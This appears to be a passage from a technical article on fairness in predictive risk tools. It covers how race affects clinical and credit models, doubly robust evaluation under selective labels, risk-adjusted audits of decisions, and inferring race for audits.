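*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (2025), a larger breast cancer study, also found gains for some groups and losses for others. Including race gave the best calibration in every group. The model with race identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and White women who would.

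### When the same input means different things

Race can also help a model interpret its other inputs. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants had higher rates of colorectal cancer but were less likely to report a family history of it and more likely not to know whether they had one.

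A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but did not raise them among Black participants. A model without race used one weight for everyone, so a family history raised the predicted odds by 26% regardless of race. As a result, the model lowered its risk estimates too much for Black participants with no recorded family history. Including race, and letting the weight of family history depend on it, raised the Black share of the high-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4% but only slightly improved the model's ranking of people by risk.

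The methods that use the attribute only in training cannot reproduce this benefit, because their scores ignore the new patient's race.

Credit scores may have a similar flaw. If they give too little weight to loans repaid to lenders outside the mainstream, and minority borrowers use those lenders more, the scores will understate how reliable minority borrowers are. A lender that could use race might rely less on credit scores for these borrowers. Forbidding the use of race could therefore widen the racial gap in loan prices.

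Removing more inputs may not close the gap either. In a simulation based on 1990 mortgage applications from the Boston area, deleting race from a random forest left most of the gap in predicted default between racial groups. Also deleting the ten inputs most correlated with race narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. The simulated defaults did not depend directly on race, so the simulation shows how other inputs can preserve a gap. It does not test the argument about flawed credit scores or measure the gap in real loan prices.

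### Kidneys, lungs and the case against using race

Some racial adjustments in medicine have also harmed the patients they were applied to. Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Older equations added a term for Black patients. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* (2025), these equations overestimated Black patients' kidney function and delayed their care.

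In 2021, a US task force recommended an equation without race, and the national transplant network required hospitals to use one from July 2022. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) recounts the dispute behind this change. Some experts thought removing race sacrificed science to politics, while others thought a yes-or-no race variable had no scientific merit because it ignored social differences and genetic ancestry.

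Recent results suggest that the new equation shifted the errors without eliminating them. *Impact of race-based and race-free CKD-EPI equations on estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2026) cites evidence that it slightly underestimates kidney function in African Americans and slightly overestimates it in other people. The consequences vary with the population:

- *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) compared the equations in 21,617 Amsterdam residents. The new one modestly increased diagnoses of kidney disease among people of African ancestry, but the old and new classifications agreed almost completely.
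- *When equations disagree* (2025) found that up to 29% of patients in its cohort no longer met the criteria for kidney disease under the new equation, which could delay their diagnosis.

Lung tests have gone through a similar change. Doctors compare a patient's result with the normal range for healthy people of the same age, height and sex. They used to match on race as well. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single equation for spirometry, which measures how much air a person can breathe out and how fast. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* (2025) explains that this equation is a weighted average of the race-specific ones. Like marginalised prediction, it applies the same mixture to everyone, whatever their race.

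Under the change, doctors classify more Black patients and fewer White patients as having abnormal results. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (2026) cites growing evidence that the single equation predicts breathlessness, walking distance, quality of life and death at least as well as the race-specific ones. But the equations for two other measures, total lung capacity and the transfer of gas into the blood, still come from White populations, so dropping race from them means judging everyone by a White standard.

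Clinicians may also support a change without understanding it. *From Recommendation to Reality* (2026) reports that most clinicians in a survey favoured the single equation, but only half correctly answered two questions about how it would change the results.

The lung equations used race to decide what counted as normal, while the diabetes and cancer models used it to predict an illness that doctors could later confirm. If pollution or poor housing has damaged the lungs of many people in a group, a separate normal range for that group can make the damage look healthy. A model that predicts a well-measured illness does not have this flaw, but a model whose recorded outcome is biased can have a similar one. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may then fail to improve the model's predictions.

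Critics also have objections that greater accuracy alone would not resolve. They argue that broad racial categories combine people with very different ancestry and living conditions, and that putting race in a formula may encourage doctors to mistake the effects of social disadvantage for biological differences. Coots and colleagues think these concerns, or a loss of patients' trust, could justify leaving race out where including it would improve health only slightly.

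Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by measuring the causes more directly. Khor and colleagues note that researchers have replaced race with other factors in some clinical models without making them less accurate for any group. But when Coots and colleagues added family history, waist measurement, income, health insurance and access to food to the race-blind diabetes model, it still underestimated the risk for Asian patients.

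## Validating the tool on everyone it will score

The designs described so far give the same defendant different scores. In the invented court, a defendant with a record scores 36.7% if the developers delete the group column before training, but the correct score is 42%. Developers usually choose between models by holding back some past cases, scoring them with each model and comparing the scores with the outcomes. The court has outcomes only for released defendants, so the obvious test uses only them and can choose the wrong model.

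### How a test on released defendants goes wrong

The table compares the two scores for defendants with a record. Each figure is a mean squared error, so lower is better.

| Defendants with a record | Score of 36.7% | Score of 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (risk 50%) | 0.2678 | 0.2564 |
| Group 0 (risk 30%) | 0.2144 | 0.2244 |
| Released defendants only | 0.2322 | 0.2351 |
| All defendants | 0.2464 | 0.2436 |

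The higher score, 42%, is better for group 1 and worse for group 0. It is better overall because group 1 makes up most of the defendants with a record. But group 1 makes up only a third of those released, so 36.7% does better in a test on released defendants, and adding more of them to the test would not change that.

Other measures of accuracy are also wrong. Suppose the tool labels everyone with a record as high risk.

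| Measure | Released defendants | All defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of high-risk defendants who would cause harm) | 36.7% | 42.0% |
| True positive rate | 61.8% | 75.0% |
| False positive rate | 28.4% | 40.3% |
| False positive rate, group 1 | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| False positive rate, group 0 | 24.5% | 28.0% |

Testing the tool only on released defendants makes it look worse at finding dangerous people and better at not flagging harmless ones. It also shrinks the measured gap in false positive rates between the groups from 40 percentage points to 27.

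A similar problem affects hotline tools. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* notes that screeners are more likely to investigate a family if the alleged abuser has a history of abuse. The county also has more information about such families, so a model may separate high risk from low risk better among them than among the families in dismissed calls. Testing the model only on dismissed calls would miss this difference in accuracy.

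### The doubly robust estimate of squared error

Coston and colleagues correct the test in the same way as they correct the training. They treat a tool's squared error on each case as an outcome, which the agency can observe only if the case received the decision under study. They then model how that error depends on the allowed inputs and the excluded attributes together:

η(v, z) = E[(Y^a − ν̂(V))² | V = v, Z = z],

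where ν̂(V) is the tool's score. For each test case they calculate

ψ = η̂(V, Z) + (1[A = a] / π̂(V, Z)) × ((Y − ν̂(V))² − η̂(V, Z)).

The estimated mean squared error is the average of ψ over all the test cases. As with the doubly robust scores, the estimate is right if either the propensity model or the error model is right. In the court example, the weighting makes the 150 released members of group 1 with a record count as 600 people, and the 300 released members of group 0 with a record count as 400.

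The procedure uses test cases that played no part in training the tools:

1. Divide the test cases at random into two halves.
2. On one half, fit the propensity model. For each tool under comparison, also fit a model of its squared error, using the cases that received the decision.
3. On the other half, use these models to calculate ψ for every case and every tool.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.
5. Average each tool's ψ over all N test cases. The 95% confidence interval is this average plus or minus 1.96 × √(var(ψ)/N).

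The interval is reliable in large samples if the typical errors of the propensity and error models shrink at least about as fast as one over the fourth root of the number of cases. Developers can also use the procedure to choose the kind of regression for each stage of building the tool.

Even the correct score has a large squared error, because nobody can tell exactly which defendants will cause harm. The correct score of 42% has an error of 0.2436, only 0.0028 less than the biased score's. Since both scores are tested on the same cases, developers should calculate the difference in ψ for each case and put a confidence interval around the average difference. With the court's release rates, they would need about 3,900 test defendants with a record before the interval around a difference of 0.0028 excluded zero. If they could observe everyone's outcome, they would need about 1,300.

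### Precision, error rates and calibration

For yes-or-no outcomes, agencies often want more familiar measures. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* gives doubly robust versions that use the pseudo-outcome φ from doubly robust training. If H is 1 for a case the tool labels high risk and 0 otherwise, the estimates are:

- **Precision:** Σ φH / Σ H
- **True positive rate:** Σ φH / Σ φ
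- **False positive rate:** Σ (1 − φ)H / Σ (1 − φ)

The sums include every test case, whatever decision it received. In the court, the pseudo-outcomes add up to 420 for defendants with a record and 140 for those without one. Precision is therefore 420/1,000, the true positive rate is 420/560, and the false positive rate is 580/1,440. These match the correct figures in the earlier table.

To check calibration, testers group the cases into ranges of scores and compute the average φ in each range, which should be close to the scores in that range. For a range with n cases, the 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 × √(var(φ)/n). For the 1,000 defendants with a record, the interval is 42% plus or minus 5.3 percentage points. If judges had released everyone, the margin would be 3.1 points.

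The paper compared this approach with two common tests. One checks scores against recorded outcomes for all cases, including those where an intervention may have changed the outcome. The other uses only cases without intervention. In the simulation with 100,000 cases, where the researchers knew every potential outcome, the doubly robust results came closest to the truth. The setting was favourable because the propensity and outcome models both had the correct form.

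On the Allegheny County hotline data, the three tests disagreed about which model better predicted another report within six months if nobody investigated.

| Test | Calls used | Model that looked better |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | All | The model of recorded outcomes |
| No intervention | Dismissed calls | Neither |
| Doubly robust | All | The model of risk without investigation |

The doubly robust test may have had its own bias, because it filled in missing outcomes using the model that predicts risk if there is no investigation, which was one of the two models being compared. The propensity correction reduces this problem but may not remove it.

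The researchers therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on the formula. They checked which children each model would have missed, and they tested how well the two models ranked investigated children by risk of placement outside the home, which neither had been trained to predict. The model of risk without investigation scored a placed child higher than one who was not placed 62% of the time, compared with 48% for the model of recorded outcomes, which is slightly worse than guessing. This difference supports the doubly robust result.

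The choice of test also affected the findings about race. The model of risk without investigation seemed poorly calibrated by race when checked against recorded outcomes. Screeners had investigated Black families more often, and the paper attributes the apparent problem to investigations lowering the recorded rate of further reports. Under the doubly robust test, this model was well calibrated for both Black and white families, while the model of recorded outcomes understated risk for both.

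All of these estimates assume consistency, training ignorability and positivity, as the training does. A test cannot reveal a confounder missing from the data. If the court had never recorded group membership, the doubly robust test would estimate a 36.7% risk for defendants with a record, and the biased score would pass perfectly. These tests also cannot detect label bias.

### Why testers need the attribute

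Testers need the protected attribute even if the tool is not allowed to use it. If the attribute influenced past decisions, they need to include it in the propensity and outcome models. They also need it to compare results between groups.

In the court, the scores of 42% and 14% are perfectly calibrated for defendants as a whole, but not within each group.

| Group | Average score | True average risk |
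|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| 0 | 23.3% | 16.7% |

An agency would see no sign of this without the group column. More training data would not fix it, because the tool has to give both groups the same score for the same record.

The tool can be hardest to check for the group that judges treated most harshly. Among defendants with a record, the estimated risk has a margin of error of 8.0 percentage points for group 1 and 5.2 for group 0, even though group 1 has more people. Judges released so few members of group 1 that each outcome has a large effect on the estimate. The tool understates this group's risk by 8 points, which is about the same as the margin of error, so a test with these 600 people might not detect the problem.

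### Auditing decisions with risk-adjusted regression

With or without a tool, an agency also needs to know whether it treats equally risky people alike in its decisions. The usual method is a regression that estimates how the decision varies by race after controlling for other recorded facts. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) explains two ways this method can go wrong.

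Omitted-variable bias can make decisions look discriminatory when they are not. For example, this can happen if loan officers consider payment history, which is missing from the data, and payment history differs by race.

Included-variable bias arises when the regression controls for something that does not justify the decision. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma for promotion. The Supreme Court ruled the requirement unlawful because it excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have compared Black and white employees with the same education, hiding the effect of the requirement.

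Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues work through a simplified version of the case in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. Only employees with diplomas can be promoted, and their chances rise with experience, which does not differ by race. Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, and the employer promotes half of the diploma holders in each group, so the promotion rates are 35% and 15%. Controlling for experience alone leaves the full 20-percentage-point gap, while controlling for diplomas as well eliminates it.

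Controlling for too little or too much can therefore give the wrong answer, and most facts are partly relevant. *The Correlated Proxy Problem* (2025) argues that researchers studying selection should control only for how well people meet the selection criteria. Jung and colleagues propose a similar solution, called risk-adjusted regression:

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the recorded information, including the protected attribute.
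2. Compare decisions between groups, controlling only for that risk.
3. Test how much the result would change if the risk estimates were wrong.

The second step fits the model

logit P(A = 1 | group, risk) = θ_group + g(risk),

where A = 1 is the decision under audit, such as a search, and g is a flexible curve. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive θ for a group means that its members receive the decision more often than equally risky members of the comparison group.

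The researchers applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk people they believed were carrying a weapon, and recorded whether they found one. They frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The researchers used frisks from 2008 and 2009 to estimate the chance of finding a weapon, then examined decisions in 2010 and 2011.

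| What the comparison controls for | Odds of a frisk, Black relative to white | Odds of a frisk, Hispanic relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| All recorded facts | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for every recorded fact hid most of the disparity. Those facts included "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some racial groups but were a weak predictor of whether someone had a weapon. Controlling for risk produced a larger disparity than controlling for nothing, because the white people police stopped were more likely to be armed. Among people stopped, the model's estimates were 2.7% for white people, 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people.

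The disparity remained when the researchers allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. In the later work, Jung and colleagues replace this test with a simpler one. The analyst chooses a limit on the average gap between true and estimated risk, then calculates the smallest and largest disparities consistent with that limit and the data.

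A simpler audit would compare the outcomes of decisions, such as how often each group repays its loans. A higher repayment rate among Black borrowers than white borrowers may mean that the lender held Black applicants to a higher standard, but it can also arise when the standard is the same. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and the lender approves everyone above 90%. Black borrowers will repay more often even though both groups faced the same threshold. In the later paper, Jung and colleagues raise a related objection to comparing error rates. Part of the court's gap in false positive rates arises because more members of group 1 have high risks, even among those who would cause no harm.

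Risk-adjusted regression can give awkward results for a tool that may not use the attribute. Suppose the court now detains everyone with a score of 40% or more, which means everyone with a record, or 75% of group 1 and 33% of group 0. A regression that controlled for the record would find no disparity. But the court would detain group 0 members with a record and release group 1 members without one, even though they all have a risk of 30%. At equal risk, the rule is harsher on group 0. The old judges were harsher on group 1, detaining half of its members at that 30% risk and a quarter of group 0's.

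Jung and colleagues include the attribute because omitting it would misstate people's risk. Women, for example, reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a model that omits sex overstates women's risk. However, an agency legally barred from using the attribute cannot base its decisions on estimates that include it. A risk-adjusted disparity in those decisions may result from the ban, and the audit alone is not enough to determine whether the disparity is justified.

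A single number can also hide differences across risk levels. In New York, police frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but the reverse was true at high risk. An auditor should therefore plot decision rates against risk for each group before averaging them.

### Testing when nobody recorded the attribute

Many organisations have no data on race. US mortgage lenders must collect it, but Regulation B generally prevents other lenders from doing so. Auditors often infer race from names and addresses instead, most commonly with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For a person with surname s living in area g, BISG estimates the probability of belonging to racial group r as

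P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′).

The sum runs over all racial groups. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.2% of the country's Black population and 0.05% of its white population. The formula gives a resident with that surname an 86% chance of being Black. A later version also uses first names.

The method assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This assumption can fail because relatives often live near one another. The method's use in enforcement has also been controversial since US regulators relied on it in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have more recently considered tests that use inferred race.

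In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested the version with first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They assigned each voter to the most likely group. Of the voters whom the method labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. It labelled 32% of all Black voters as white.

If such mistakes are random, they make groups look more alike. In the court, suppose an auditor correctly identifies the group of 80% of the people in each group. The tool understates group 1's average risk by 10 percentage points, but the auditor would see a shortfall of only 5.5 points among the people they place in group 1.

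Real mistakes are not random. Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average car insurance premium in their zip code for a standard driver of their age and sex. The table shows how much higher each group's average monthly premium was than that of white voters.

| Group | Reported race | Expected from random mislabelling | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
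| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Random mistakes in inferring race would have reduced the estimated Black–white gap in premiums by about a third, but the estimate was more than a quarter too large. The mistakes depended on an area's racial make-up and wealth, which were also related to premiums. After controlling for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still 31% larger with inferred race than with reported race. The problem may be smaller for outcomes less closely tied to location, since the researchers had assigned premiums by zip code. An auditor with only inferred race could not tell from these data whether the estimated gap was too large or too small.

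Auditors can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group, but this can also over- or understate a disparity. Xin and colleagues describe two more cautious approaches. One calculates the full range of disparities consistent with the data. The other, called BIRDiE, corrects the estimate by assuming that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, area of residence and other recorded characteristics.

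Asking people to report their race avoids these guesses, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) notes that the chance of a missing label can depend on a person's group. It studies race, sex and their combination, because a model can look acceptable on each attribute separately and still harm a subgroup.

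### Privacy-protected audits

Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe an audit system at LinkedIn, where only about 6% of US members have reported their race or ethnicity. The company first tried to correct the self-reported sample for differences between people who answered and people who didn't. The corrected estimates got the direction of bias right, but their size was hard to calibrate. LinkedIn now combines self-reports with BISG in a procedure that keeps race data separate from the data of the team whose product is under test:

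1. An audit team calculates each member's probability of belonging to six racial or ethnic groups. It randomly changes 5.26% of the self-reported answers so that nobody can be sure of an individual's answer.
2. The audit team and the product team encrypt their member identifiers in a way that lets them match records without revealing who the members are. They delete the identifiers after matching.
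3. The audit team uses the probabilities to calculate weighted totals from the product team's encrypted results.
4. The product team decrypts only the totals for each group.

Airbnb and Meta have built related systems, but both rely on outside organisations for part of the work. LinkedIn's system runs entirely within the company, which could help an organisation that is not allowed to share sensitive data.

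LinkedIn used the system to test two AI systems that rank members or recommend items, and found no statistically significant disparities. Its standard was lenient because it required only that the groups' confidence intervals overlap, and intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. The audit also left out members outside the United States and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws. For the recommendation system, every group's result was less than 80% of the figure for the full test data, which suggests that the audited members were not representative of all users.

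Encryption protects the data but does not correct errors in the inferred race. It also makes it harder to test a tool trained on biased decisions. The product team could calculate a pseudo-outcome for each case, and the audit team could average these by race without seeing them. But if past decisions depended on race, the product team would need race to calculate the pseudo-outcomes correctly, and the system is designed to hide race from that team.

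## When past decisions rested on information the data lack

Training ignorability fails if an unrecorded factor affected both the decisions and the outcomes. Suppose a judge detained people who seemed agitated in court, and agitated people were more likely to cause harm. Even among people from the same group with the same criminal record, the defendants released would then be less likely to cause harm than those detained.

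Lenders can have this problem even if they never meet their applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that staff may override a credit score because of a court judgment that is missing from the data. New privacy rules or a change of data provider may also have removed a lender's access to an input that an earlier score used. Applicants' own choices matter too, since some turn down a loan after a better offer elsewhere.

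### A numerical case

Suppose that in each group in the invented court, half of the defendants with a prior record seemed agitated at their hearings, and that the court made no note of it.

| Group | Demeanour (unrecorded) | Defendants | Released | Risk of harm if released | Released defendants who caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | 300 | 120 | 45% | 54 |
| 1 | Agitated | 300 | 30 | 70% | 21 |
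| 0 | Calm | 200 | 180 | 20% | 36 |
| 0 | Agitated | 200 | 120 | 45% | 54 |

Each group has as many releases and harmful outcomes as before, so the court's data are identical to those in the earlier example. The plug-in and doubly robust methods therefore still produce a score of 42%, but if judges had released everyone, 47.5% would have caused harm.

The doubly robust test would not reveal the error either. It would put the mean squared error at 0.244, when it is really 0.252.

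The records don't even show whether 42% is too high or too low. If agitated defendants were as dangerous as calm ones, 42% would be correct. If they were less dangerous, because most were frightened by their first time in jail, 42% would be too high.

### Putting limits on the error

The least demanding remedy is to work out how much the answer could change. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, start from the difference in risk between cases that did not receive the decision under study and cases that did, among cases with the same recorded facts:

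δ(v, z) = P(Y^a = 1 | A ≠ a, V = v, Z = z) − P(Y^a = 1 | A = a, V = v, Z = z)

If r(v, z) is the recorded rate of bad outcomes among cases that received the decision, the true risk is

μ(v, z) = r(v, z) + (1 − π(v, z)) δ(v, z).

Training ignorability implies that δ is zero. Rambachan and colleagues instead ask the analyst to choose lower and upper limits for δ, then calculate the range of risks that the data allow. In the court, δ is 10 percentage points in both groups. An analyst couldn't know that, but could calculate ranges under several assumptions about the detained defendants.

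| Assumed risk of detained defendants, compared with released defendants with the same recorded facts | Possible average risk of defendants with a record |
|---|---|
| The same | 42% |
| Between 1 and 1.5 times as high | 42% to 54.8% |
| Between 1 and 2 times as high | 42% to 67.5% |
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 16.5% to 71.5% |

The uncertainty is greatest for the group that judges released least often. With a ratio of up to 1.5, the risk could range from 50% to 68.8% in group 1, but only from 30% to 33.8% in group 0.

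Analysts can also base the limits on other evidence. A mortgage lender may be able to see whether rejected applicants defaulted on a credit card. It could use those defaults to limit its estimate of mortgage defaults if it assumes that card defaults are as informative about rejected applicants as about accepted ones. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit differences in outcomes. The usual alternative is to limit how strongly unrecorded facts swayed the decisions, which they consider hard to judge when people made the decisions.

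### An application to personal loans

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2.0% of those loans defaulted within five months. The researchers assumed that applicants who did not receive a loan would have been at least as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded facts, and tested different limits on how much more likely.

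They first compared an ordinary score, trained on the funded loans, with a cautious score that gave each applicant the highest risk consistent with a ratio of up to 2. If the bank funded the safest third of applicants, switching to the cautious score would change the decision for 10.1% of all applicants.

They then tested another ordinary score. Its mean squared error was 0.143 if unrecorded facts played no part, and could be anywhere from 0.138 to 0.182 if the ratio was allowed to reach 2. On funded loans, the error was 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for those with higher incomes. The ranges of possible error for the two groups did not overlap until the ratio reached 1.69. The two groups' true errors could therefore be equal only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

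A finding that holds up to 1.69 is fairly robust, but these error figures are strangely high. If 2% of borrowers default, scoring every borrower at 2% would give an error of about 0.02. The application is better evidence of how the method works than of how well a bank's real scores perform.

Calculating the limits requires no new data and exposes nobody to a new decision. But somebody has to defend the chosen ratio, which cannot be confirmed from the records. An agency also has to decide which score in the range to use. If the invented court used the highest risk consistent with a ratio of 1.5, the average score would rise by 10 points in group 1 and 5.5 in group 0. The uncertainty would hurt group 1's members more, and it exists largely because past judges released so few of them.

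### Could another tool do better?

Regulators often need to know whether another tool would be as accurate as the current one and less discriminatory. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies this question when many outcomes are missing. It describes each possible tool by three numbers: its error for each of two groups, and the gap between the groups on a chosen measure of fairness. A tool is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no other tool with the same inputs is at least as good on all three and better on one.

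Their most useful result for this problem makes no assumption about how people made past decisions. It applies when accuracy means classifying cases correctly and fairness means selecting equal shares of both groups. The method checks whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put an existing yes-or-no tool on the frontier. If none would, it builds a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

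However, the check may often be inconclusive. In the invented court, with no assumption about the detained defendants, the risk for people with a record could be anything from 16.5% to 71.5%, so quite different tools could be best. Liu, Molinari and Velez can estimate the frontier itself if they assume training ignorability, but that assumption is in doubt here. They have not yet published an application to real data.

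### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, including a similar share of agitated ones. A lenient judge's records then contain outcomes for people a stricter judge would have detained.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to compare a tool with human decision-makers. Suppose the most lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge released 70 of another 100, and ten of those 70 caused harm. The method, called contraction, uses the tool to rank the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and counts the 20 with the highest scores as detained. If eight of the remaining 70 caused harm, the tool did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison uses only recorded outcomes, so nobody has to guess how someone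 a judge detained would have behaved.

Contraction uses only the most lenient judge's cases and cannot test a tool at a higher release rate than that judge's. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and describes another approach, which fills in a missing outcome as bad if several decision-makers consistently rejected the case. That would be risky where the protected attribute influenced decisions, because if every judge shared a prejudice, the data would show bad outcomes for the people they rejected because of it.

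### Estimating what a judge who released everyone would see

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) use differences between judges to estimate risk among all defendants. If one judge released everybody, the rate of harm in that judge's cases would equal the average risk. No such judge exists, so they extrapolate from lenient judges to a release rate of 100%.

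Suppose 26% of released defendants cause harm under a judge who releases 70% of defendants, 28% under one who releases 80%, and 30% under one who releases 90%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a 100% release rate gives an average risk of 32% for all defendants. This implies that half of the defendants whom the most lenient judge detained would have caused harm. If 80% of them would have, the true average would be 35%, so the estimate would be too low.

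Analysts who distrust the line can calculate limits on the average risk instead, as Rambachan and colleagues explain. In the example, the most lenient judge detained ten of every 100 defendants, and 27 of the 90 released caused harm. The average risk must therefore be between 27%, if none of the ten detained would have caused harm, and 37%, if all of them would have.

Both approaches require that the assignment of cases to judges be as good as random, and that judges affect defendants' conduct only through the decision to release them. A judge who released many people but also set stricter conditions would break the second requirement.

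### Measuring and removing disparities in New York

Arnold and colleagues applied their method to New York City arraignments from the same five years that Yang and Dobbie studied. Judges released 76% of white defendants and 69% of Black defendants before trial. Of those released, 27% of white defendants and 34% of Black defendants missed a hearing or were arrested again. Some judges released at least 85% of defendants.

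They define algorithmic discrimination as a difference in average scores between Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. In the regression

score = α + Δ × Black + φ × Y^a + error,

Black is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one, and Y^a is misconduct if released. The disparity is Δ. For a tool that adds up weighted inputs, it equals

Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ,

where βₖ is the weight on input k, and Γₖ is the racial gap in that input among defendants with the same potential outcome. Suppose that, among such defendants, 40% of Black people and 30% of white people have a prior felony conviction, and that a conviction adds 8 points to the score. This input would then contribute 0.8 points to the disparity.

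The researchers don't know how detained defendants would have behaved, so they cannot calculate these gaps directly. Instead, they use the lenient judges to estimate the overall misconduct rate and how misconduct varies with race and with each input. In the example, they would then subtract 0.1 from the felony input of every Black defendant to remove the gap, and fit the final model to the adjusted inputs.

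The conventional model, trained on released defendants without race as an input, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those it gave white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Nearly every input contributed to the gap. At the city's average detention rate, the model would recommend release about 5% less often for Black defendants than for white defendants who would behave the same way.

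Correcting for the missing outcomes of detained defendants reduced the mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs as well eliminated the gap, and the error was still 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. Arnold and colleagues call this a "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, and removing the gap slightly reduced it.

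The researchers used the extrapolation to train the new models and to estimate their accuracy, so an error in it could affect both. They got similar results when they extended the pattern in other ways, which is reassuring but doesn't show how the people whom every judge detained would have behaved. Their outcome also includes new arrests, which may be subject to label bias.

The definition of discrimination is also debatable. Jung and colleagues' objection to comparing error rates applies here too, because error rates can differ between groups even without distorted inputs if one group has a higher average risk. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that a model that satisfies their definition will generally fail at least one other definition.

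Like Johndrow and Lum's method, the input adjustment requires each new defendant's race, and Arnold and colleagues warn that this could count as disparate treatment. They also describe a version with weights chosen so that the disparities cancel out. That version requires a new defendant's race only if race is one of its inputs.

Leniency comparisons need no new experiment, but they need many cases, several judges with different release rates, and records of which judge decided each case. A small county may have none of these. The differences between judges also meant that some defendants went to jail because they happened to get a strict judge, while lenient judges released some people who then caused harm. An agency that uses these records benefits from inconsistent treatment that it would normally try to prevent.

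### Approving some applicants at random

An agency can most directly find out what happens to people it usually rejects by accepting some of them. Monedo, a financial technology company, did this with small loans in Spain. Kozodoi and colleagues had data on 39,579 applications the company had accepted in the usual way, 18,047 it had rejected, and 1,967 it had approved at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

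In the normal portfolio, 39% of loans were bad, compared with 66% in the random sample. The random sample contained 1,967 loans, so the 66% estimate has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. It also requires no assumption about why the company had rejected people.

The researchers used the random sample to check other ways of estimating a credit score's performance. The table shows the typical error in each estimate for two measures, the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) and the share of the lender's loans that would be bad if it accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants.

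| Method of evaluation | Error in estimated Brier score | Error in estimated share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting accepted loans | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Bayesian | 0.007 | 0.013 |

The Bayesian method uses an existing score as a first guess at each rejected applicant's chance of default. It repeatedly fills in the missing outcomes at random according to those chances and averages the results over all applicants, accepted and rejected. Its accuracy depends on the first guess, though in simulations even poor guesses gave better results than ignoring rejected applicants.

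The doubly robust method did worse than testing on accepted loans alone. Kozodoi and colleagues, who had to adapt the method for credit scoring, blame its poor performance on the difficulty of predicting the tool's errors from 2,409 features. Positivity may also have failed, because a lender that applies a strict cut-off gives some kinds of applicant no chance of a loan. The result is a good reason to check doubly robust tests against a random sample where one exists, though it doesn't show that they fail in courts or child welfare, where human decisions vary more.

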